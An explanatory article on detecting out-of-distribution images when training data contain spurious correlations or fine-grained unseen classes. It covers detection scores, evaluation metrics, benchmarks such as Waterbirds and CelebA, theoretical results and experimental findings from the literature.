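# Detecting out-of-distribution images when training data contain spurious correlations or outliers resemble known classes

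## How a classifier flags unfamiliar images, and which ones are hard

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. An image classifier assigns every picture a label from a fixed list, even when no label fits. A detector decides whether to keep that label or flag the picture as OOD. Images that belong to the training classes are called in-distribution (ID).

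Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate how this goes wrong with a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in its training pictures appear against water, so the network can output "waterbird" with high confidence for a photograph of a boat on water, even though there is no bird in it. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, gives a medical example in which a diagnostic model relies on an imaging artefact and then accepts any image that contains it.

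### Scores and thresholds

A classifier with C classes ends in C raw numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These probabilities add up to 1 across the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". Suppose the boat gets a logit of 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird. Softmax then gives waterbird about 98%. That figure depends only on the gap between the two logits, so it doesn't measure how much the picture resembles a waterbird.

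A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold λ. It accepts the input if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD if S(x) < λ. Researchers usually choose λ so that 95% of ID images pass. This requires no OOD images, but it does not control how many OOD images also pass.

Simple detectors differ mainly in their choice of S. The oldest common choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), max_k p_k, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also showed that the softmax probability is misleading when read on its own as a measure of confidence. MSP can still work as a score, because a score only has to rank ID images above OOD images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a baseline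 that is not trivial to beat.

The energy score, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the denominator of the softmax formula:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. ID images tend to have lower energy, so the score is −E(x). *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, explains that this score uses the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, if one image has logits 4 and 0 and another has logits 10 and 6, the gap is the same, so MSP is 98.2% for both. Their energy scores at T = 1 are about 4.0 and 10.0, so a threshold between those values would separate the two images.

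ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, and it nudges the image slightly before scoring it. Regmi's supplementary material writes the nudge as

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S(x; T))

where S(x; T) is the largest softmax probability at temperature T. In words, every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability. The method relies on the nudge raising that probability more for ID images than for OOD images. How large to make ε is an awkward question. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, left the nudge out of their own tests of ODIN, on the grounds that tuning it may require the very outliers that the detector will face later.

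MSP, energy and ODIN all start from the classifier's outputs. The Mahalanobis score starts from its internal features, the vector h that the network computes before the final layer. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each training class and scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre μ_c, measured relative to the spread Σ of the features:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

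An image far from every centre gets a low score. All four scores are "post hoc", meaning anyone with a trained classifier can compute them without retraining it.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Almost all comparisons of detectors use the same two metrics. As an example, the table below gives hypothetical MSP scores for ten images, five of birds from the known classes and five out-of-distribution.

| | Scores |
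|---|---|
| Birds (ID) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Foreign images (OOD) | 0.96, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID images through. Lower values are better. These errors are called false positives because ID is by convention the positive class. With only five birds, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.70. Two of the five OOD images, scoring 0.96 and 0.80, also pass, which makes FPR95 40%.

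AUROC, which involves no threshold, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Five birds and five foreign images make 25 pairs. The birds at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five foreign images, those at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore four each, and the one at 0.70 outscores three. The bird scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%.

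AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the weakest bird scored 0.58 instead of 0.70, the threshold would have to drop to 0.58, four of the five foreign images would pass, and FPR95 would double to 80%. AUROC would fall only to 76%. FPR95 depends heavily on the ID images that the classifier finds hardest, which is appropriate for a user who must accept nearly all legitimate inputs. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, reports an extreme case. On one benchmark of bird pictures, ODIN ranked most pairs correctly, with an AUROC of about 85%, but its FPR95 was 100%, meaning it flagged none of the foreign images at the standard threshold.

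Even a detector with a very high AUROC makes some confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which is among the easiest OOD tests. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing images. Some papers report TNR95 instead of FPR95. TNR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector catches at the same threshold, so the two always sum to 100%.

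### Two ingredients of an image

The boat photograph is hard because part of it is familiar. To make that precise, Ming and colleagues write an image as a function of two ingredients:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

The invariant features z_inv are the cues that make the image a member of its class, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws. The environmental features z_e, such as a water background, may accompany the class but do not define it. This division is a human judgement about what should define the class. The function τ stands for whatever process combines the two kinds of features into pixels. Nobody computes τ, and the classifier receives only the image x, without labels showing which pixels belong to which kind of feature.

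A conventional OOD input has neither the invariant nor the environmental features of the training data. For the bird classifier, Ming and colleagues give the example of a cat indoors. A spurious OOD input, such as the boat on water, has an environmental feature from the training data but no invariant feature of any training class. The name comes from "spurious correlation", a statistical link in the training data between an environmental feature and a label. Ming and colleagues found that detection gets worse as that link gets stronger.

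Regmi adds fine-grained OOD, where the object belongs to no training class but its invariant features closely resemble those of one. Regmi's example for the bird classifier is a hen. The definition sets no numerical cut-off for "closely resemble", so fine-grained OOD is a matter of degree, unlike the other kinds, at least as they are defined.

An OOD image can be both spurious and fine-grained, because its background determines whether it is spurious or conventional and its object determines whether it is fine-grained. A hen in a kitchen resembles the training birds only in its object, while a hen beside a pond also has a familiar background. Much real OOD data is probably both spurious and fine-grained, since a camera that photographs known species in a habitat will also photograph unknown species there. The terms "near" and "far" OOD, also common in the field, do not capture this distinction.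 Valdenegro-Toro defines near OOD as lying close to the training data in feature space, and an image can be close because of its background, its object or both.

The hen also shows that it can be unclear whether an image belongs to a foreign class. A hen is a bird that lives on land, so "landbird" is arguably the correct answer and not an error to be flagged. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier test that treated a leopard as an outlier for a classifier with a "cat" class. The labels alone don't determine whether the model should count leopards as cats or reject them. They propose testing only with narrow known classes, such as particular species, because an unseen species plainly belongs to none of them.

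### Outlier exposure

Post-hoc scores take the classifier as they find it. Outlier exposure changes the training instead: the classifier learns its ordinary task and, at the same time, learns to be uncertain on a set of outliers. In general form, as Zhang and colleagues state it, the loss is

E_(x,y)∼D_in [ L(f(x), y) ] + β · E_x′∼D_out [ L(f(x′), U) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss L, averaged over labelled training images from D_in. The second is an average over outliers x′ from a separate set D_out, which need no labels. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C, and β sets how heavily the second term is weighted. If L is cross-entropy, the second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes, which means 50% each for two bird classes and about 1.1% each for 90 classes. After training, a foreign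 image should therefore get a low MSP, so the detector can still use a simple threshold.

A variant penalises ID images whose energy rises above one margin and outliers whose energy falls below another. This widens the energy gap between the two groups, which the energy score later uses to distinguish them.

All of this requires a suitable D_out. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from WebVision, a large collection of web images, and removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds so that nothing from their tests would leak into training. About 1.9 million images remained, and a training run used at most 70,000 of them. Such a collection takes effort to clean, and it may still not resemble the images the classifier receives in use. Valdenegro-Toro warns of this gap for a related approach, which trains a separate output to tell ID from OOD images. That output does well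 on the kind of outliers it trained on but fails on others, because the set of possible outliers is practically unlimited. The same concern applies to outlier exposure, since it also learns from a finite sample of foreign images.

One response is to make artificial outliers, known as virtual outliers, to stand in for D_out. ASCOOD, the method in Regmi's paper, makes them from the training images alone.

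### The benchmarks that recur

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut from photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and placed on water or land backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird. An experimenter can therefore set the correlation r, the fraction of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land. Ming and colleagues used 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and Regmi used about 0.9. The background gives no information about the label at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 a classifier could label 90% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

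The spurious OOD images for Waterbirds show land or water with no bird. This isolates the effect of the background, but leaves open how a detector would treat an unfamiliar object against a familiar background. Some ID images are also hard. A waterbird on land is a valid input, but a classifier that relies on the background may well give it a low score. Enough such images would lower the 95% threshold, and the detector would then accept more of the scenery images as ID.

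CelebA, a large set of face photographs, provides a spurious correlation between hair colour and gender. The classifier sorts faces into grey hair and non-grey hair, and gender is the environmental feature. In the training set of Ming and colleagues, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women. The spurious OOD images show bald men, who have the environmental feature of being male but lack the hair that both classes depend on. They are otherwise ordinary faces, so they resemble ID images far more than an empty lake resembles a picture of a duck.

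For conventional OOD, experimenters test the same classifiers on unrelated image collections. Ming and colleagues used house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of scenes (LSUN and iSUN). They observe that the scenes are less clearly foreign to a bird classifier than the digits are.

Aircraft and Car test fine-grained OOD detection by removing some classes at random before training and using their images as outliers at test time. Aircraft has 90 known classes and 10 unseen ones, and Car has 150 known and 46 unseen. The unseen aircraft come from the same source as the known ones and presumably share their skies and runways, so their images are likely to be familiar in both background and shape, although the benchmark accounts only for shape.

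In Zhang and colleagues' splits, the Aircraft test has about 3,000 ID images but only about 330 images of unseen classes, compared with more than 1,800 for Car. Results also depend on which ten classes are unseen. Across their three random splits, MSP detected 29.9%, 15.9% and 18.5% of the unseen aircraft at the 95% threshold. Regmi's supplementary material lists one split per dataset, so a gap of a few points between two methods on Aircraft could partly reflect the choice of split.

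## Why spurious correlations make outliers look familiar

Ordinary training does not discourage a bird classifier from using the water in a picture. If waterbirds usually appear on water, the background is evidence about the label, and a classifier that uses it makes fewer mistakes on images like its training images. Ming and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve exactly to work out what the best possible classifier does with an image that has a familiar background but no bird. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) introduced the model to study a different problem, the failure of classifiers when known classes appear in new surroundings.

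### The best classifier uses the background

The model has two classes. The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and η is the share of waterbirds. The invariant and environmental features of an image are lists of numbers that follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves):

z_inv ~ N(y · μ_inv, σ_inv² I)

z_e ~ N(y · μ_e, σ_e² I)

The invariant features of waterbirds scatter around μ_inv and those of landbirds around −μ_inv, with variance σ_inv² in every dimension. The environmental features follow the same pattern with their own mean μ_e and variance σ_e². Only μ_e and σ_e change from one environment e to another. An "environment" is a source of data, such as one collection of photographs containing both kinds of bird, rather than a single background.

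Suppose a network's features φ are some linear mixture of z_inv and z_e. Then φ is Gaussian too, with mean y · μ_Φ and covariance Σ_Φ. To find the best classifier, divide the probability density of φ for waterbirds by its density for landbirds and apply Bayes' rule. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

log [ P(y = 1 | φ) / P(y = −1 | φ) ] = 2 μ_Φᵀ Σ_Φ⁻¹ φ + log [ η / (1 − η) ]

This is Lemma 1 of Ming and colleagues. The left side is the log-odds, which in a two-class network equals the difference between the two logits. The right side is linear in φ, so the best classifier adds up the features with fixed weights. If φ lists the invariant and environmental features side by side, the weights are 2μ_inv/σ_inv² and 2μ_e/σ_e². The weight on the environmental features is zero only if μ_e is zero, which means the background carries no information about the label.

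A small example shows how much background information can raise accuracy. Suppose one number describes the bird's shape, with mean +1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and variance 1 for each, and the classes are equally common. Shape alone then gives 84% accuracy. Adding an equally informative number for the background raises that to 92%.

Real networks trained on Waterbirds behave roughly like this weighted sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) includes an experiment that reverses the usual task, so that the network predicts the background and the bird is the misleading cue. The network predicted the background accurately when no bird was present but did poorly when bird and background conflicted. Results on the usual task were similar. The networks had learned the intended feature but also gave weight to the misleading one.

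### A short-cut that works in every training environment

The best weight on the background, 2μ_e/σ_e², generally differs from one environment to the next. That suggests a remedy: insist on a single classifier that is optimal in every environment at once, and the background should drop out. Lemma 2 identifies when this fails. Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of environmental dimensions. If E ≤ d_e, and no environment's mean μ_e is a combination of the others, there is always a direction p of length 1 and a positive number β such that

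pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β for every training environment e.

The projection pᵀz_e reduces the whole background to one number. The best weight on that number is 2β in every environment, so it passes the test of having the same optimal classifier everywhere, just as an invariant feature would. Ming and colleagues call p a "short-cut" direction.

As an invented example, suppose a coastal and an inland collection of bird photographs have two background features: how much water is visible and how blue the picture is. Coastal waterbirds average (1, 0.5) on these features, with variance 1, and inland waterbirds average (0, 2.5), with variance 2. Landbirds in each collection average the negatives of these values. The best weights on the two features are (2, 1) for the coastal photographs and (0, 2.5) for the inland ones, so no single pair of weights suits both. When waterbird backgrounds are projected onto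 p = (0.6, 0.8), the coastal ones average 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, with variance 1, and the inland ones average 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, with variance 2. The ratio of mean to variance is 1 in both collections, so β = 1 and the best weight on the projection is 2 in both.

A classifier that uses both the bird's shape and the short-cut is 92% accurate on the coast and 96% accurate inland, compared with 84% for shape alone. Inland, the short-cut alone reaches 92%. Lemma 3, which Ming and colleagues take from Rosenfeld and colleagues, gives the general condition under which a classifier that uses only the background beats the best invariant classifier. When the classes are equally common, this happens in every environment where σ_e β is greater than ‖μ_inv‖/σ_inv, meaning the short-cut separates the classes better than the invariant features do.

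Adding environments can rule out this shortcut. Each one adds an equation that p must satisfy, and p has only d_e components. A third collection whose waterbirds average (1, 0) with variance 1 would have a ratio of 0.6 along p instead of 1, and no other direction would work for all three collections. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate cases, E > d_e environments rule out every linear shortcut. They also expect this condition to fail for images, because backgrounds can vary in far more ways than there are labelled environments.

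### An image with no class feature can reach any confidence

Now give this classifier an OOD image. Its background is z_e, and the foreign object in it has features z_out that are perpendicular to μ_inv, so the object is no evidence for either class. The invariant part of the log-odds is then zero, and what remains is

P(y = 1) = σ( 2β pᵀz_e + log [ η / (1 − η) ] )

where σ( ) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Solving for the background that produces a chosen confidence c gives

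pᵀz_e = (1 / 2β) · log [ c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c)) ]

This equation has a solution for every c between 0 and 1, so for any level of confidence, there is an input with no class feature that reaches it. This is Theorem 1 of Ming and colleagues. With equally common classes and β = 1, a projection of 1.10 gives 90% confidence, 2.30 gives 99% and 3.45 gives 99.9%. If 90% of the training images were waterbirds, a projection of 1.20 would give 99% confidence in "waterbird". A classifier that used only z_inv would give the same image a confidence no higher than the base rate, which is 50% for equally common classes.

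A projection of 2.30 is not extreme in the invented example, where about 10% of coastal waterbird photographs and about 42% of inland ones have a background at least that strong. If an experimenter removed the birds from those photographs, the classifier would still be 99% confident.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The proof assumes that the features are a linear mixture of the invariant and environmental parts, that the classifier on top of them is linear, that the distributions are Gaussian, and that there are no more environments than environmental dimensions (d_e). Real networks are not linear, but the non-linear case may be worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear classifier that uses only invariant features near the training environments and uses the background elsewhere. It differs from the ideal invariant classifier on a share of the training data that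 shrinks exponentially with d_e. For 100 environmental dimensions and a typical choice of constants, that share is about four in a million, so ordinary amounts of data would hardly reveal the difference. The construction does not show whether training would find such a classifier.

An outlier can look familiar even if z_out is not exactly perpendicular to μ_inv. If a boat's features pointed slightly towards "landbird", they would shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, which a stronger water background could outweigh.

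The more serious gap is that an OOD image can receive high confidence and still be detected. Whether it passes depends on the threshold, which is set by how confident the model is on ID images. If the birds are removed from the coastal photographs, leaving only the backgrounds, and the MSP threshold is set so that 95% of the original photographs pass, about 88% of the empty scenes also pass. The threshold is only about 62% confidence because some birds have a shape and a background that point to different classes. But if the average shape values are three times as large, at +3 and −3, ID images become so confident that far fewer than 0.1% of the empty scenes pass, even though the theorem still holds and the confidence of the empty scenes has not changed. In this model, detection fails badly only when the background is at least about as informative as the class feature.

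The theorem also covers only confidence, so it doesn't show how well a score based on distances in feature space would work. An empty scene may get a confident label and still lie far from every training image in that space. Experiments are needed to fill both gaps.

### Stronger correlation, worse detection

In 2021, Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on data with different degrees of spurious correlation and computed energy scores. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and ColorMNIST, which consists of handwritten 0s and 1s on backgrounds of four colours. Each 0 has a red background with probability r and a purple one with probability r, and each 1 has a green background with probability r and a pink one with probability r. Colour carries no information about the digit at r = 0.25 and matches the digit 90% of the time at r = 0.45. The spurious OOD images are other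 digits on the training colours. The table gives FPR95 in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over four runs for spurious OOD and as the average over three test sets for conventional OOD.

| Training data | Correlation r | Spurious OOD | Conventional OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 19.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 37.4 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 74.39 ± 12.50 | 51.3 |
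| CelebA | 0.7 | 70.18 ± 1.76 | 12.1 |
| CelebA | 0.8 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 13.9 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.25 | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.35 | 13.50 ± 1.90 | 0.4 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.45 | 30.45 ± 10.42 | 7.6 |

ColorMNIST gives the clearest evidence that spurious correlation hurts detection, with the error on spurious OOD images rising more than fivefold as the correlation strengthens. On Waterbirds, the error rises from 59.89% to 74.39%, which is only slightly more than the spread between runs, and the whole increase occurs between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. CelebA shows almost no change, but the range tested is narrow because Ming and colleagues did not go below 0.7, where too few training images would have remained.

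Two features of the Waterbirds results do not follow from the theorem. First, at r = 0.5 the classifier in the model should ignore the background and give an empty scene 50% confidence, but the detector accepted about 60% of the empty scenes, three times its error rate on conventional OOD. Correlation is therefore not the only reason these scenes are hard. They come from the same collection as the training backgrounds, so they may look familiar to the network whether or not the background predicts the bird. Second, as the correlation rose, errors on conventional OOD images, which lack familiar backgrounds, rose by 32 points, more than twice as much as errors on spurious OOD. For pictures of house numbers, FPR95 rose from 15% to 44%.

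Accuracy on ordinary test images would have given little warning. On Waterbirds, it fell from 96.9% to 94.7% as r rose from 0.5 to 0.9. On ColorMNIST, it stayed above 99.9% throughout, while FPR95 on spurious OOD images rose from 5% to 30%.

To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues looked at which label each spurious image received. The classifier called 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes landbirds. On CelebA, it assigned 86.5% of the bald men to grey hair, the class in which most training images show men. The water and land scenes are strong evidence that the background was responsible, since they contain little else. The CelebA result is less conclusive because bald men, like grey-haired people, are probably older than average, so age may have contributed as well as gender.

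Zhang and Ranganath repeated the correlation experiments with their own versions of the three datasets in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They also found that scores based on the classifier's outputs detect spurious OOD less well as the correlation grows, in some cases no better than chance. Their absolute numbers differ from the 2021 ones, partly because they sorted CelebA into blond and non-blond hair, and partly because Waterbirds results depend on the random seed that determines which bird goes on which background. Two researchers following the same procedure can therefore get noticeably different error rates on Waterbirds.

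The size of the failure also varies between networks. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, ran the same test with the energy score on larger networks, all pre-trained on about 13 million images. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for three convolutional networks and 56.8% for ViT-B/16, a transformer, which splits an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The smallest transformer had an FPR95 of 79.5%, so architecture does not fully explain the difference.

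Ghosal and colleagues also measured how often a network kept its correct label for a bird when they moved the bird from water to land or from land to water. ViT-B/16 did so for 93.9% of image pairs and the largest convolutional network for 92.9%, yet their error rates on empty scenes differed by 39 percentage points. A network can therefore label birds correctly when the background changes and still be confident about a scene with no bird.

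### Output scores and feature scores

Ming and colleagues compared three scores computed from the network's outputs (MSP, ODIN and energy) with two computed from its features (Mahalanobis and Gram). The Gram score checks whether the features vary together as they do on training images. The table gives FPR95 in percent, first for spurious OOD and then for conventional OOD, at r = 0.7 for Waterbirds, 0.8 for CelebA and 0.45 for ColorMNIST.

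| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.68 / 47.53 | 83.70 / 22.60 | 42.99 / 3.15 |
| ODIN | 77.25 / 34.06 | 81.07 / 11.49 | 38.06 / 1.88 |
| Energy | 74.22 / 37.35 | 71.28 / 13.94 | 30.45 / 7.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35 / 0.80 | 78.75 / 2.33 | 14.97 / 0.04 |
| Gram | 58.25 / 0.65 | 81.21 / 3.11 | 4.33 / 0.05 |

Feature scores nearly solve conventional OOD detection. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score reduces FPR95 from MSP's 47.53% to 0.80%. For spurious OOD, it reduces FPR95 only from 74.68% to 69.35%. The Gram score does better on Waterbirds and much better on ColorMNIST, but neither feature score matches the energy score on CelebA.

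A plot of the CelebA features helps explain the difference. The two hair classes form separate clusters, with men and women well mixed in each. Images of house numbers lie far from both clusters, so any reasonable measure of distance will flag them. Images of bald men lie between the clusters and partly overlap them, so distance is of little use for detecting them.

Later studies disagree about how good the Mahalanobis score is on this task. In Regmi's tests on Waterbirds at a correlation of about 0.9, it did far worse than MSP on spurious OOD, with an FPR95 of 93.60% against 60.41%. Zhang and Ranganath found that it performed poorly whatever the strength of the correlation, with little variation. On Waterbirds, it could do worse than output scores even when the correlation was strong. They suggest that the network's features encode the background whether or not it predicts the label, which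 would also fit the high error rate at r = 0.5 in the 2021 study.

They also point out that they computed the score from the last layer before the output, whereas Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers. Deciding how to combine the features requires some OOD images for validation, so the 2021 Mahalanobis figures may be better than a user without such images could obtain.

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results by using a pre-trained ResNet-50 without training its features on the task. They compared eleven existing scores on five spurious-OOD benchmarks. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was 87.9% for MSP, 49.2% for Mahalanobis and only 4.8% for KNN, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. The general-purpose features evidently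 contain enough information to distinguish an empty lake from a lake with a duck on it. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds usually made detection worse, especially for feature scores. Raising the correlation from 50% to 90% harmed output scores most, as in the earlier studies.

Feature scores do not succeed on every dataset. On CelebA, with blond and non-blond hair as the classes, all eleven scores had an FPR95 above 94%. MSP's AUROC was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The advantage of feature scores also shrinks when there are many classes. One of the benchmarks uses 100 ImageNet classes, and its spurious OOD images are photographs of things like a bird feeder with no hummingbird. On that benchmark, MSP reached an AUROC of 83.1% and Mahalanobis only 58.4%.

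Softmax does particularly badly with two classes and a strong correlation. Zohrabi and colleagues suggest this is because the background tilts the boundary between the classes, so an empty lake falls far from the boundary and gets a high score, while a waterbird on land falls close to it and gets a low one.

### Why invariance training barely helps

Several methods try to train a classifier not to rely on the background, using labels that identify the environment each training image comes from. Ming and colleagues compared five of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss.

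Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ on which one classifier w is optimal in every environment. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, it solves

min over Φ and w of (1/E) Σ_e R^e(Φ, w), where w must minimise R^e(Φ, ·) for every e

In practice, training replaces the condition with a penalty. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) minimises the loss on whichever combination of label and environment, such as waterbirds on land, has the highest loss. DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot predict an image's environment from them, and CDANN is a variant that takes the class into account. The table shows FPR95 on spurious OOD in percent, using the energy score.

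| Training method | Waterbirds (r = 0.7) | CelebA (r ≈ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 71.28 ± 4.12 |
| IRM | 72.41 ± 13.27 | 70.09 ± 3.67 |
| GDRO | 70.79 ± 11.51 | 68.77 ± 4.56 |
| REx | 73.83 ± 15.26 | 72.43 ± 3.21 |
| DANN | 72.81 ± 13.47 | 70.01 ± 7.47 |
| CDANN | 72.37 ± 14.20 | 69.87 ± 4.19 |

GDRO does best on both datasets, but its gains of 3.4 and 2.5 points are smaller than the spread between runs. REx does slightly worse than ordinary training on CelebA.

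Lemma 2 offers an explanation, which is clearest for IRM. The short-cut pᵀz_e meets IRM's condition because its best weight is 2β in every environment. Including it also lowers the loss, because it carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that whenever E ≤ d_e, the linear classifier that minimises the IRM objective uses environmental features, so even a perfect solution to the IRM problem would depend on the background. They extend their results to REx and similar objectives.

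However, the lemma does not explain all five results. GDRO gives more weight to images with misleading backgrounds, on which a shortcut that does well on average can do badly, and it does not require the same classifier to be optimal everywhere. DANN penalises any feature whose distribution differs between environments, as the shortcut's does. In the example above, the shortcut's projections are more spread out inland than on the coast.

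The experiments also differ from the model. According to Zhang and Ranganath, the 2021 study used knowledge of the nuisance feature, such as the background, to create the environments. If one environment holds the water pictures and the other the land pictures, the type of background cannot vary with the label within either environment, but z_e does in Lemma 2. The share of waterbirds would also differ between the environments, whereas the model keeps η fixed. The results agree with the lemma but do not test it directly.

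A simpler reason may be that all five methods aim to classify birds correctly against new backgrounds and train only on images that contain a bird. None includes a term that rewards low confidence when the bird is missing. Changing how the classifier trains can still help. Zhang and Ranganath improved the detection of spurious OOD images by reweighting the training images so that background and label became independent.

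## Why unseen classes that resemble known ones are accepted

A classifier that ignored backgrounds completely would still accept many unseen aircraft, because an unseen variant shares genuine class features with the known ones.

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish two variants of an airliner. Variant A has a short fuselage, variant B has a long one, and both have plain wingtips. Variant C, absent from the training data, has A's short fuselage but upturned wingtips. Fuselage length separates A from B perfectly, so the classifier can tell them apart without using the wingtips.

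This is easy to show for a linear classifier. Let ℓ be −1 for a short fuselage and +1 for a long one, and let w be 0 for plain wingtips and 1 for upturned ones. The log-odds of B are aℓ + bw + c. For a training image with label y (1 for B, 0 for A) and predicted probability p of B, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to b is (p − y)w. This gradient is always zero because w is 0 in every training image, so b stays at its starting value, or shrinks to zero if training penalises large weights. Once b is zero, C gets the same logits as A, and neither MSP nor the energy score can separate them. A deep network would first have to compute w from pixels, and learning to tell A from B does not require this. If its internal features leave out the wingtips, the Mahalanobis score cannot separate C from A either.

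With 90 known variants, a network probably does learn something about wingtips, because some of those variants differ in them. An unseen variant can still be accepted when it differs in a learned feature. For example, the logit for A might add up ten features, each contributing 1 on average, and vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of A's images would be about 8.4. If C lacks one of the ten features, its logit averages 9, and about 74% of its images are accepted. A car that shares two of the features has an average logit of 2 and is almost never accepted.

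### The familiarity hypothesis

The ten-feature example follows *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), which proposes that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because foreign images lack familiar features, not because they contain new ones. A foreign object activates fewer of the features with positive weights, so its largest logit (the "max logit" score) is low. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images of the known classes activated about ten features above a value of 1, while images of the other four classes activated only about six.

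To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not the background, they trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes outlines of the objects. They blurred each object but not its surroundings and recorded which features weakened. They then compared each image of an unseen class with the average known image and worked out which features accounted for the difference in max logit. In the image with the lowest max logit, the object-related features that normally raise the logit were only weakly active, which lowered it by 6.23. All other object-related features together lowered it by 1.29.

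Across 857 images of unseen classes, this one group of features accounted for almost all the variation in the score. The effect changed sign in the images with the highest max logits, which activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known image does. A detector accepts these outliers, so the experiment supports the hypothesis for the detector's failures as well as its successes. The experiment probably understates the role of shape, since blurring leaves an object's outline intact.

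Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- Max logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, because it weights features separately for each class. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.3%, against 59.7% for Mahalanobis.
- Hiding a known object should make it look foreign. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- Training on additional labelled classes should help. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 further classes to the training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

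How well Mahalanobis works depends on the kind of outlier. It nearly solved conventional OOD detection in the experiments of Ming and colleagues, but it did badly here, where known and unseen classes came from the same collection.

A simpler possible explanation for the third is that the extra classes forced the network to learn details it had lacked. A distance score should then have improved too, but Mahalanobis still reached only 58.8% with the extra classes. The extra training seems to have helped mostly by sharpening the features of the known classes.

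### Missing features and unused ones

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image belongs to a known class. When they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The model could distinguish cats from vehicles without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'.

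A detector can fail because the network never learned the relevant feature, or because the score uses it poorly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images with the correct labels. No real detector has that information. They call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible". On ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's, this error was still above 5% for the largest model they tested, a transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The term is somewhat too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

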